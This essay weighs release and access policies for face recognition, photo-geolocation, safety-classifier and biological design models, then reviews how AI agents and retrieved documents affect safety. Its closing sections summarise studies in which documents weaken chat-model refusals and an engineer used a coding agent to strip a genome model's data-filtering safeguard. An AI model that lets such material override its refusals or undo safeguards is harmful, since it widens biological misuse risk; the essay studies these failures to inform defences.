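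A face recogniser turns a photograph into a vector and compares that vector with a stored one, much as an embedding model compares texts. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match. Speaker recognition does the same with voices. The system's owner chooses the threshold, as Grother explains in *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk about testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

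Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, whereas a database search usually takes one for every person in it. Suppose two different people match by mistake with probability f, and the database contains N people. Someone who isn't in the database will then match at least one person in it with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N × f, as long as N × f is small.

Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million:

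500 × 0.000001 = 0.0005, or 1 visitor in 2,000.

If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino gets about five false alarms. A police force that used the same threshold to search 12 million photographs would get an average of 12 wrong people per search, so it would need a much higher threshold. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* reports that the formula fits most search algorithms, but that a significant minority work differently, and some of those keep the false alarm rate steady as the database grows.

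f also differs between groups of people. Grother recalls that a 2019 NIST study found higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young, with large differences between algorithms. In another of Grother's examples, a database contains 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, and people only match others in their own group. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 in the smaller group and 1 in 10 million in the larger. After 1,000 searches for people from each group, the smaller group has about 200 false matches and the larger has 8.

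Publishers of face recognition models can use NIST's tests instead of measuring all this themselves. The tests are free, open to developers worldwide, and use photographs that developers can't see in advance. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists false matches and misses by age, sex and race. A publisher could put these results in the model card, along with the thresholds used and a warning that very small, blurred faces can produce false matches.

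A false match can have serious consequences. Police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks after face searches returned the wrong man. Human review is the usual safeguard, but Grother warns that people are bad at comparing photographs of strangers.

More accurate face recognition models would prevent some wrongful arrests but would also make surveillance easier. In 2026 Grother placed a portrait from 2004 among photographs of 12 million other people and searched with ten algorithms. The algorithms found the portrait from pictures taken up to 17 years later, including one in full profile. Anyone with an equally accurate open-weight model and a large collection of labelled photographs could identify strangers in much the same way.

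### Models that locate photographs

Models that identify where a photo was taken raise a similar concern, because a stalker could use one to work out where someone lives or works. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) published the code for their model, PIGEON, but withheld the weights to limit misuse. PIGEON put 40.4% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the right place and beat a leading professional player of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game, in all six of their games.

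PIGEON itself would have been little use to a stalker. It needed four street-level images facing different directions, and only 5.4% of its guesses were within a kilometre of the true location. A second model, PIGEOTTO, worked from a single ordinary photograph and came that close on 11.3% of the pictures in one benchmark. Haas and colleagues acknowledged that neither model could reliably identify a street, and they were more worried about later models.

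Withholding the weights still made some sense as a precaution, and other researchers could study the method from the code. But the protection was incomplete, because PIGEOTTO was trained on existing collections of Flickr and Wikipedia photographs, and a capable team could probably have trained a similar model.

By 2025, general models had made the decision less important. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared closed, open-weight and fully open models that take pictures and text. Nearly all could locate photographs to some extent, and they did especially well on pictures like those on social media. The closed models were the most accurate overall, so a specialised open-weight model that clearly beat the closed models at finding the right street would still add a serious risk.

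A publisher can check for this by running the new model and the best available ones on the same everyday photographs, then comparing how often each places a photograph within a kilometre of its true location. Accuracy to within 25 kilometres, for example, is useful for research but little help to a stalker.

Researchers have suggested other protections. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a geolocation benchmark, recommends limiting access to vetted researchers and training models to decline requests for precise locations. Refusals would help mainly on hosted models. *Not Where You Think* (2026) proposes altering photographs before people post them, in ways that make them harder for models to locate but barely change how they look. If this works on enough models, it would help even against those already public, but it can't protect photographs already online.

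### Open safety classifiers

Many people who need a classifier for threats, images of child abuse or synthetic speech can't build one. With open weights, a small forum or a charity can examine a classifier's mistakes, adapt it, and run it without sending users' private messages to another company.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight classifiers, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Unlike most classifiers, which learn a fixed set of rules in training, these models read a policy written by the platform each time they run, then reason about whether a message breaks it. A forum for cancer patients and a children's game can use the same model with very different rules, and can change those rules without retraining it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes ready-made policies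 for protecting teenagers, which the company added in March 2026.

Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI admits classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks than these more flexible models.

OpenAI's release checks for gpt-oss-safeguard focused on what someone could do with the models as chatbots. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* explains that chat isn't their intended use, but nothing prevents it once the weights are public. OpenAI added no biological or hacking data in training, so it relied on its earlier worst-case fine-tuning study of gpt-oss instead of running a new one. That seems reasonable, because the underlying chat model was already public.

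The language tests were less useful to platforms. OpenAI measured performance in several languages only in chat, and notes that this doesn't directly assess classification. A platform whose posts are mostly in Swahili would learn little from these tests about how many threats the model would miss.

Misses and false alarms are the most important figures for any protective classifier, and a publisher should report both for every supported language. A single accuracy score can be very misleading when harmful material is rare. Suppose a platform has a million messages, 1,000 of which contain threats, and its classifier catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

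- correct flags: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990.

The classifier is about 99% accurate, but only 8% of the messages it flags contain a threat. If the platform automatically deleted every flagged message, it would remove about 11 innocent messages for every threat. The fake-speech detector that failed on air-traffic radio is an extreme case of the same problem. A publisher can't know how common threats will be on each platform, but an operator who has both error rates can do this calculation.

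### Detectors for vetted users only

Releasing a detector's weights also helps the people it is meant to catch. They can test a private copy to learn what it misses without an operator noticing, whereas the operator of a hosted detector can limit attempts and close suspicious accounts. The danger is greatest when many platforms rely on the same detector, since one weakness would then affect all of them.

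This is a good reason to share some detectors only with vetted platforms, researchers and investigators. Another reason applies to abuse imagery, since a model that recognises such images could also help someone find them. Independent testing of these models is also hard because possessing the test material is generally a crime. A developer that restricts a detector should therefore arrange for an authorised body to test it and publish the error rates, which would reveal much less than releasing the weights.

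The case for openness is stronger for text classifiers. Harmful messages take many forms, so defenders benefit from being able to adapt a classifier. A platform that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can keep its detailed policy private, so that someone with the weights has only part of the system. Platforms can also use a public classifier for routine moderation and a restricted one for the most serious material.

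### Errors and deliberate surveillance

Documentation works best when the user wants the model to be right. A clinic that knows its transcriber produces text that nobody said during pauses can filter out silence, keep the recordings and have doctors check each note. A shop that knows its face recognition model's false match rate can raise the match threshold or decide not to use the model.

Even well-meaning users may ignore a warning, as the hospitals using Whisper did, and a publisher of open weights has few ways to enforce one. According to Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that its policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses on the hosted service. For the open-source version, it pointed to the model card.

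Regulators can restrict the organisation that uses a model, regardless of who published it. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after finding that its system had produced thousands of false matches. The EU also regulates particular biometric uses.

Surveillance needs this kind of limit even when the model makes no mistakes. A government that transcribes intercepted calls or identifies protesters wants an accurate model, and a detailed model card would help it choose one. The same is true of a stalker, who is also much harder for a regulator to find than a pharmacy chain. A publisher can hinder such uses only by withholding or restricting a model that is clearly better at identifying or locating people than those already public. Few transcription models or safety classifiers would meet that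 condition, but a model that reliably identified the street where a photo was taken probably would.

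## Which biological models warrant scrutiny, and who should get them?

Most biological tools probably need little more than an honest model card. The exceptions are tools that could help a skilled person make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. Developers have good reason to check who gets their weights, because one serious misuse could kill many people and nobody can recall a published model. Anyone can now download many of the riskiest tools.

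### What protein and genome models can design

Design models can now propose working proteins that differ a lot from anything in nature. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the main results. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 generated a fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is useful for making drugs. Across seven targets, its designs attached 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods. Researchers have also used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting phages were viable.

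Designing a phage, which infects bacteria, is still far from designing a human pathogen. Chan and colleagues distinguish several achievements, roughly in order of difficulty: predicting a structure or function, improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, generating a gene, generating a whole genome, building a viable organism, and building one with hazardous properties. They know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory. They also cite evidence that sequences generated by Evo 2 often lack the large-scale organisation of natural genomes.

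What a model predicts can matter more than how advanced it is. Predicting whether two proteins will bind is one of the easier tasks and has many ordinary uses. Predicting which mutations would help a virus escape immunity is also only prediction, but the results bear directly on how dangerous a pathogen could become.

### Why checks for chat models fit badly

Biological tests of chat models mostly measure whether the model could guide a novice through work that normally takes training. A protein-design model gives a novice very little help because it returns a string of letters or a set of coordinates, and someone without laboratory experience wouldn't know which outputs to trust or how to use them. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* raises the separate concern that some of these tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. The users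 to worry about are people who already have a laboratory and know how to work in it.

How much AI helps depends on who uses it. According to Chan and colleagues, a lone actor mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can pool its skills and equipment to act on what it learns. A state programme may gain less in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but even a modest improvement there could have larger consequences.

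Checking users is more practical for a virus-design model than for a chat model, because almost everyone with a good reason to run one works in biology and can show it. More than a billion people use AI, mostly for ordinary reasons, and no developer could vet them all. Vetting is much weaker against a scientist with real credentials and bad intentions, which is why Chan and colleagues single out insiders as a separate risk.

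Refusals are also less useful here because a design tool receives a sequence or a target shape, and the same input could come from a vaccine developer or an attacker. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of tools that predict how deadly or contagious an emerging virus is. Vaccine developers need these predictions, but someone else could use them to help design a deadlier or more contagious variant.

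Testing is also difficult because a developer who asks a model for its most dangerous designs might get some, and would then have to secure or destroy them. Tests on harmless organisms avoid most of this problem but provide weaker evidence about the real hazard. Developers also can't just test only the largest models, because GovAI considers it an open question how well training compute indicates a biological tool's risk.

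### The Global Risk Index

The most systematic attempt to find the risky tools is the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. The team found 890 tools through a literature search, 196 by asking experts and 45 through targeted searches (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). From these 1,131 tools, it picked out 367 that might be at the frontier of their fields, then narrowed them to 57, chosen to cover a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

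The tools fall into eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties. The team assessed each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning how far it could help with particular harmful tasks, and on its maturity and availability. The team then combined these assessments into the ratings that RAND summarises by colour.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Recommended response |
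|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | High priority for reducing risk |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Case-by-case review |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Several of the Red tools can help with tasks such as predicting which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The 23% share applies only to the 57 leading tools, and the share among ordinary biological tools is presumably much lower.

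The most quoted figure from the Index is that 61.5% of the Red tools, or eight of 13, are fully open source. Biologists usually use that term to mean that the code, training data and weights are all public. The count is less misleading than the percentage, because changing the status of one tool would move the share by almost eight percentage points.

Availability also contributed to the ratings, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable tool with restricted access. The 61.5% figure therefore can't show that developers are especially careless with dangerous models. Another result from the Index, reported by Chan and colleagues, is more useful for that question. The team found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, so developers of the more dangerous tools apparently weren't restricting them any more than other developers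 restricted harmless ones.

Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not disclose which tools it covers. Publishing a list of dangerous tools that anyone can download would be unwise, but without one, outsiders can't dispute a rating and a university can't look up whether one of its own models is Red. Developers can at least apply the published scoring rubric themselves.

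### What the Observatory adds

The ratings are also ageing. Almost as many biological tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, and most of the 57 were less than 18 months old when the team did its research. RAND is therefore building a successor that it can update continuously, described in its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

The Observatory will have a public website with summaries, and more detailed dashboards for trusted government users. RAND wants automated searches to eventually find new tools almost as soon as they appear. A language model would first screen the tools' technical descriptions, and experts would then review the tools that looked most important.

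Developers would enter a model's characteristics and their release plans into a calculator, which would estimate the risk and suggest safeguards. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate, which is sensible because developers would be describing their own models and could leave out details to get a lower score.

Zakaria presented these plans in January 2026, and the project's page still describes the Observatory as in development. It doesn't seem to have published any new ratings, so the 2025 Index remains the main source for the number of tools of serious concern. If the calculator works, it may be more useful than the dashboards, because it would reach developers before they release the weights.

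### How many tools have safeguards

In 2025, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, reported that fewer than 3% of the models in Epoch AI's biology database had any safeguards, counting data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the figure as 3% of 375 tools. Villalobos and Atanasov also reported that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

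A larger, later count produced nearly the same percentage. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2% had a documented safeguard. That total includes leading chat models such as GPT-5.2, 95% of which had safeguards. Among the other models, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. Across the whole database, 2.5% of models had a documented risk assessment and 2.3% had a test for dangerous abilities.

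These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Many of the models do something fairly harmless, such as predicting how the body will process a drug, and don't obviously need safeguards. Epoch AI also used language models to extract most of the information from papers. Its staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard but manually reviewed only 72 models in full, so they may have missed some safeguards. The Index is better evidence of a problem because it assesses whether tools capable of harm are freely available.

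Epoch AI's count is a better guide to where precautions would have the most effect. About one in five of the models (253) were fine-tuned from an existing model, and 58 of these used the ESM-2 family of protein models. A precaution in a popular base model could therefore carry over to dozens of later tools, although anyone fine-tuning the model might undo it.

### How developers released AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2

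The best-known biological models have more safeguards than most, but their developers chose very different ones. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its structure predictor, through a hosted service, but provides the weights only to people who can show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through a hosted service and has published a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research. It trained ESM3-open without certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens.

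Arc Institute let anyone download Evo 2, which was trained on data that excluded human pathogens and some others. Chan and colleagues report that later studies found fine-tuning can restore some of the ability lost through this exclusion, so excluding data is not a durable safeguard by itself once the weights are public.

The restriction on AlphaFold 3 may have as much to do with business as with biosecurity. A university biologist isn't obviously less likely to misuse the model than a biologist at a drug company, but the drug company might pay for it. Carter and Butchello observe that commercial developers often also consider responsibility and misuse when they decide on access. Voice cloning involves the same mix of motives.

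Some developers restrict access further. Google DeepMind has limited AlphaProteo to selected researchers. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would widen access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence. Restricting access also has support outside the companies. A RAND report in August 2026 listed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

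### Four risk levels

Carter and Butchello's framework is the most detailed proposal for deciding who should get a biological tool. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats. They based it on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and revised it after a workshop in September 2025.

The framework has four risk levels. At each level, the requirements depend on whether users receive the full model or only hosted access.

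| Risk level | Example | Who gets the full model | Who gets hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on diverse protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that can evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
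| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Hosting a tool lowers the requirements by one level, because the host keeps control of how people use it.

To assign a level, developers first consider how far their tool could contribute to a list of misuse scenarios adapted from the Global Risk Index. Three features can then raise the level:

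- New experimental data. Public data on pathogens is limited, so a model trained on fresh laboratory results may have abilities that no other model has. (Similar reasoning underlies proposals to grade the datasets themselves by Biosecurity Data Levels.)
- Novel designs, especially if experiments have confirmed that they work.
- Generality, meaning that the model works across many organisms.

The checks on users become stricter with each level. An institutional email address and a plausible affiliation can be enough to show that a user is identifiable and legitimate. If users must also have a reason for access, they may have to show government identification or talk to the developer by phone or video, and the developer looks for publications or other links to the scientific community. If users must have a specific project, they provide evidence such as grant documents, and the developer may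 contact a colleague who knows about the work. Carter and Butchello offer these checks as examples and expect developers to adapt them.

Licences also become stricter at higher levels. At level 2, users may share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, they may not share it at all, and Carter and Butchello suggest a signed agreement instead of a click-through licence.

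Withholding a small model's weights would often achieve little if the developer publishes everything else, because a competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model from the code and training data. Many biological models have only tens of millions of parameters, and Epoch AI found that 46% of the models in its database came with open training data. For a very large model, training an equivalent may be too expensive for most people.

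For two well-known models, the developers' policies are nearly the reverse of what the framework seems to recommend. AlphaFold 3 seems closest to the level 1 example, so Google DeepMind might be able to release it to everyone under the framework. Evo 2 resembles the level 2 example, which would require at least checking each user's affiliation before they download the weights. The viable phages could justify a higher level, since they are experimental evidence that some of Evo 2's designs work.

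### A model for one gene-therapy virus

The level 3 example involves adeno-associated virus (AAV), which many gene therapies use to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. AAV isn't known to cause disease, but many people have antibodies from natural exposure that can make the treatment fail. Suppose a university laboratory trains a model on AAV genomes to design variants that get past this immunity, so that more patients could receive gene therapy.

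Carter and Butchello place this kind of model at level 3. The ability to evade immunity would be dangerous in a harmful virus, and the model produces new designs instead of scoring existing ones. But the model is unlikely to work for viruses other than AAV, which limits its use to an attacker.

Suppose a scientist at a small gene-therapy company now asks the laboratory for the weights. The laboratory would confirm her email address and employer, then verify her identity more carefully, perhaps with a video call. It would also check that the company does relevant work and that she has a reason to use the model. If a training module on misuse were available, she would complete it. Her licence would forbid her to pass the model on.

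For hosted access, the laboratory would only need to check her email address and affiliation. It could then watch for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden surge in requests or attempts to enter sequences from another virus. If she wanted to adapt the model to her company's data, the laboratory could offer hosted fine-tuning and screen the data she uploaded. An anonymous user would get neither the weights nor hosted access.

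The model might belong at level 4 if the laboratory trained it on several unrelated families of viruses, because it would be more general. A large programme of new experiments on pathogen variants could also move it to level 4. A model that only predicted whether an AAV protein would bind to a particular small molecule would be much like the level 1 example, and the laboratory could publish it without checking who receives it.

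The case also shows a gap in the framework. A general genome model might be at level 2, but someone with its weights could perhaps fine-tune it on AAV data to get something like the level 3 model. Counting generality as a risk factor only partly addresses this. A better test would be a version of the adversarial fine-tuning that Thinking Machines used on Inkling. The developer would fine-tune the general model for a specialised but harmless task and consider its performance when choosing a level.

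The framework also has no explicit step for judging marginal risk, which here would mean checking whether an older open-weight model designs AAV variants about as well. Its criterion of new experimental data is a rough substitute, since a model trained on data that nobody else has is more likely to add to what older models can do.

### Reproducibility and fairness

Many scientists object to restrictions because they must be able to repeat each other's work. Most journals and many funders require authors to make their data and tools openly available, so a laboratory that restricts its model may have fewer places to publish. Carter and Butchello interviewed a group whose epidemiological model was reserved for US government agencies, and the group reported serious difficulty publishing its results.

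But reproducibility only requires that reviewers and other competent scientists can get the model, and Carter and Butchello want developers to treat peer review and reproduction as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. Sometimes the code alone is enough to judge a new technique. The journal Science has already published a study with limited access to its data and tools. The study examined weaknesses in DNA screening, and Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science arranged tiered access because some of the material could help people avoid the screening.

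Restrictions still limit research. A student in another field can't casually try a level 4 model on a problem its developers never thought of. That is a good reason to reserve the upper levels for tools with a clear hazard.

Fairness is harder to ensure, because a researcher at a famous university can easily prove that she belongs to the scientific community, while someone at a new institute in a poorer country may have no well-known employer, few publications and no institutional email address. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised this problem. Another interviewee pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could expose them to intimidation or funding cuts.

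A well-run hosted service may be more accessible than an unrestricted download for laboratories without powerful computers or a machine-learning specialist. They get little from a file of weights but can use a hosted tool through a web page. The service would have to be free or cheap, though, and a person should be able to consider unusual applications that an automated check would reject. Publishing the access criteria and each country's rejection rate would also help outsiders judge whether the process was fair.

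### Costs and incentives for academic laboratories

Uploading weights costs almost nothing, but managed access takes money and staff for as long as people use the model. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello about hosting bills and legal fees for licences, and someone also has to check each applicant. US national laboratories said they could handle all this, but researchers in other countries may be reluctant to depend on a platform run by the US government.

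A gated download is a cheaper option for tools at level 2, since a developer using Hugging Face would mainly need to add a check of affiliations. Levels 3 and 4 take more work, and sharing a platform would spread the cost. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms and offer computing resources to developers who follow suitable procedures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to create a platform for its own tools.

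Universities produce most of the biological models in Epoch AI's database, and money alone may not persuade their laboratories to take part in managed access. A laboratory that publishes everything gets more users and citations, while the risk falls on the public. Someone also has to keep managing access after the student who built the model graduates, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that high staff turnover would make even simple checks hard to maintain.

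Funders and journals are in the best position to change this, because academics need both. A funder could ask for a risk level in the grant application, before anyone has trained the model, and include hosting costs in the budget. A journal could accept managed access as meeting its sharing rules. Without such changes, a voluntary framework will probably attract careful laboratories and have little effect on the others.

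### Is digital design the bottleneck?

Some researchers doubt that better designs would make an attack much more likely, since an attacker would still need materials, equipment and a great deal of practical skill. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found that the evidence at the time did not point to an immediate risk from biological tools.

Experiments since then have partly supported the sceptics. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 novices in which those with access to language models from mid-2025 were not significantly better at completing laboratory tasks, although they made slightly more progress on some steps. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. So far, AI seems to help much more with digital work than physical work.

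However, both studies tested novices using language models. An experienced team already has practical skills, so a better design could be what it lacks. The studies can't show whether this is true, and testing it directly would be hard to do safely.

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center argue that the physical barriers still matter but are weakening. For example, companies that sell made-to-order DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed sequences could get past the screening tools then in use, a finding that led to better detection methods. The need for computational expertise may be falling too, because AI agents can now operate biological tools for their users (Frontier Model Forum, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026).

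Developers can choose a release policy without resolving this dispute. If laboratory skill turns out to be the main obstacle, managed access to level 4 tools will have caused a small number of specialists some delay and paperwork, but developers can't take back tools they published openly if design turns out to matter more. The same reasoning doesn't justify restricting level 1 tools, because that would burden far more people and prevent little harm.

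## Does a safe component become hazardous when an AI agent uses it?

It can, and biological tools are the clearest case. An AI agent is a language model that plans a job and carries it out using other software. If an agent can run a protein-design model for someone who couldn't have run it alone, the design model becomes more hazardous even though its weights haven't changed. Search components can also make a system less safe by giving a chat model dangerous material, but the harm depends mostly on the chat model.

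Testing each model separately can miss two problems. A chat model may refuse a harmful question when it has no documents, but answer it when a search step supplies some. A structure predictor may be useless to most people until an agent prepares the input and interprets the output.

### Documents that weaken refusals

*RAG-Safety-Bench*, published in September 2026, measured how documents affect a chat model's safety. The researchers supplied the documents directly, so the results did not depend on how well a search found them. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters under four conditions, using 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The table gives the share of responses that contained the correct harmful answer.

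| Model | No documents | Answer in a document | Same topic, no answer | Random harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three safety classifiers also voted on whether each response was harmful. All five models were most harmful when a document contained the answer. When the documents were only on topic, three models were about as safe as with no documents, or safer, while Phi-4 became slightly more harmful and Qwen2.5 became clearly more harmful. Qwen2.5 refused one question when it had no documents. When given documents, it responded that they didn't contain the answer, then supplied one from its own knowledge.

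These figures show that refusals weaken, but a user would have gained little because the same facts are on Wikipedia. The classifiers also agreed only moderately with each other.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied agents that fetch web pages. The researchers gave eight open-weight models 320 harmful requests, paired with 1,405 real pages chosen in advance. A language model scored each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful. The share of harmful responses rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% when the agent fetched one.

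Even pages that warned against the requested behaviour raised the average score, from 1.80 to 2.25. Pages on unrelated subjects did not raise it. Three models appear in both this study and *RAG-Safety-Bench* and behaved similarly in each, although the mixed results in *RAG-Safety-Bench* seem to conflict with these findings. Warning pages raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90, while the scores of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B barely changed. The effect therefore seems to depend heavily on the chat model.

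It also seems to be weaker in better-protected models. Nawal and colleagues found that warning pages raised the scores of all six closed models they tested, but by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet.

The publisher of an embedding model or a reranker can't test for this, but whoever builds the search system can test for it and add protections. When Nawal and colleagues filtered the agents' responses, the harmful share fell to 5.1%, close to the 3.6% for filtered responses when the agents had no page. However, the filter had a false alarm rate of 21% to 25%. Filtering the pages instead worked badly because the filter flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly supported a harmful request.

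### The Frontier Model Forum's warning

With biological tools, the user may already have the component and lack only the skill to run it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, published a brief on this problem in July 2026. The brief describes a path from ordinary scientific usefulness towards modifying or enhancing biological capabilities, bypassing safeguards and coordinating whole workflows.

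Agents could help novices along this path by choosing a tool, preparing its input, writing the necessary scripts and explaining the results. They could help experts by exploring many more designs. The Forum concentrates on tools for design, engineering, optimisation and experimental planning, and on tools that help build other tools. It leaves aside many defensive and analytic tools, such as those for harmless classification or quality control, which is sensible because a harmless tool still produces harmless results when an agent runs it well.

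The Forum wants evaluators to test agents and tools in combination and to check whether agents can rebuild restricted tools from published papers. For riskier work, it suggests access limits, extra authorisation, logs and human review. It also advises companies to monitor whole sequences of tool calls and code, because each prompt may look harmless on its own.

The brief draws on conversations with experts and contains no new experiments. Several other groups ran experiments in 2026.

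### How well agents run the tools

The RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven agents. Many scored about 80% on questions about which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic design problem. The agents could operate two published tools, though most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data. Closed models frequently refused.

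Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, split a sensitive protein-design job into a planning task and eight practical steps. They withheld the details that could help someone misuse the test. They tested 15 models from 2025, seven of which refused every task. They also gave three of the tasks to 11 human specialists. The table compares the specialists' average scores, out of 1, with those of the two best models.

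| Task | Specialists | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the whole job | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running the design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The models were much weaker at deciding what to change in the protein. Gemini 3 Pro did best on that step, with an average score of 0.30, and five of the eight models that attempted it scored zero. Cai and colleagues estimate the success rate for the whole job by multiplying the rates for the eight practical steps. For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives

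1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.027,

or about one attempt in 37. A persistent user could try again or correct a bad step, but a novice might not recognise which step was bad.

Newer agents can complete a whole design job. In August, Anthropic published *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). In this benign experiment, two Claude models designed small proteins to attach to specific targets. People picked the targets, but the agents made every design decision and installed the open-source design tools themselves. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets. For one target from an earlier public competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs attached, compared with 9 of the competition's 245.

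Anthropic had supplied a good deal of expertise, though. The agents worked from a prompt of about 16,000 words that explained how a specialist runs such a project, and had a computing budget of $10,000 for a single target. But the company has published the prompts, so other users don't need to write their own. The physical work still required a laboratory.

In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much biological tools improve an agent's ability to choose hazardous mutations. They scored the choices of 15 models against existing laboratory measurements, or software estimates where none existed. A score of 0 is the average measured mutation, and 1 is one standard deviation riskier. The combined score was 0.359 without tools and 0.475 with them, but the share of choices among the riskiest tenth rose only from 21.4% to 23.5%.

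Most of the measured ability therefore came from the language models. The tools may have contributed even less than the scores suggest, because the agents that used them also got up to four rounds of revision. Wang and colleagues tested extra rounds without tools, but found the results too noisy to separate the two effects. The test also covered only single mutations, which is far from designing a working pathogen.

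Studies of people are consistent with the agent tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of computer-based biology tasks where the two were compared. But the language models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. An agent that does the work itself could avoid some of the mistakes people make when they use a chatbot.

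Physical work remains harder to assist, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found in a laboratory trial that language models saved novices time and attempts on cell culture.

### Agents that undo safeguards or rebuild tools

Agents can also weaken the protections that developers rely on when they publish or withhold a tool. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how one of them, an AI engineer with no biology background, used a coding agent to weaken a published genome model's data-filtering safeguard in a weekend. They judged the result low-risk because better models were already public. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards built into the tools to block agents are ineffective against current agents.

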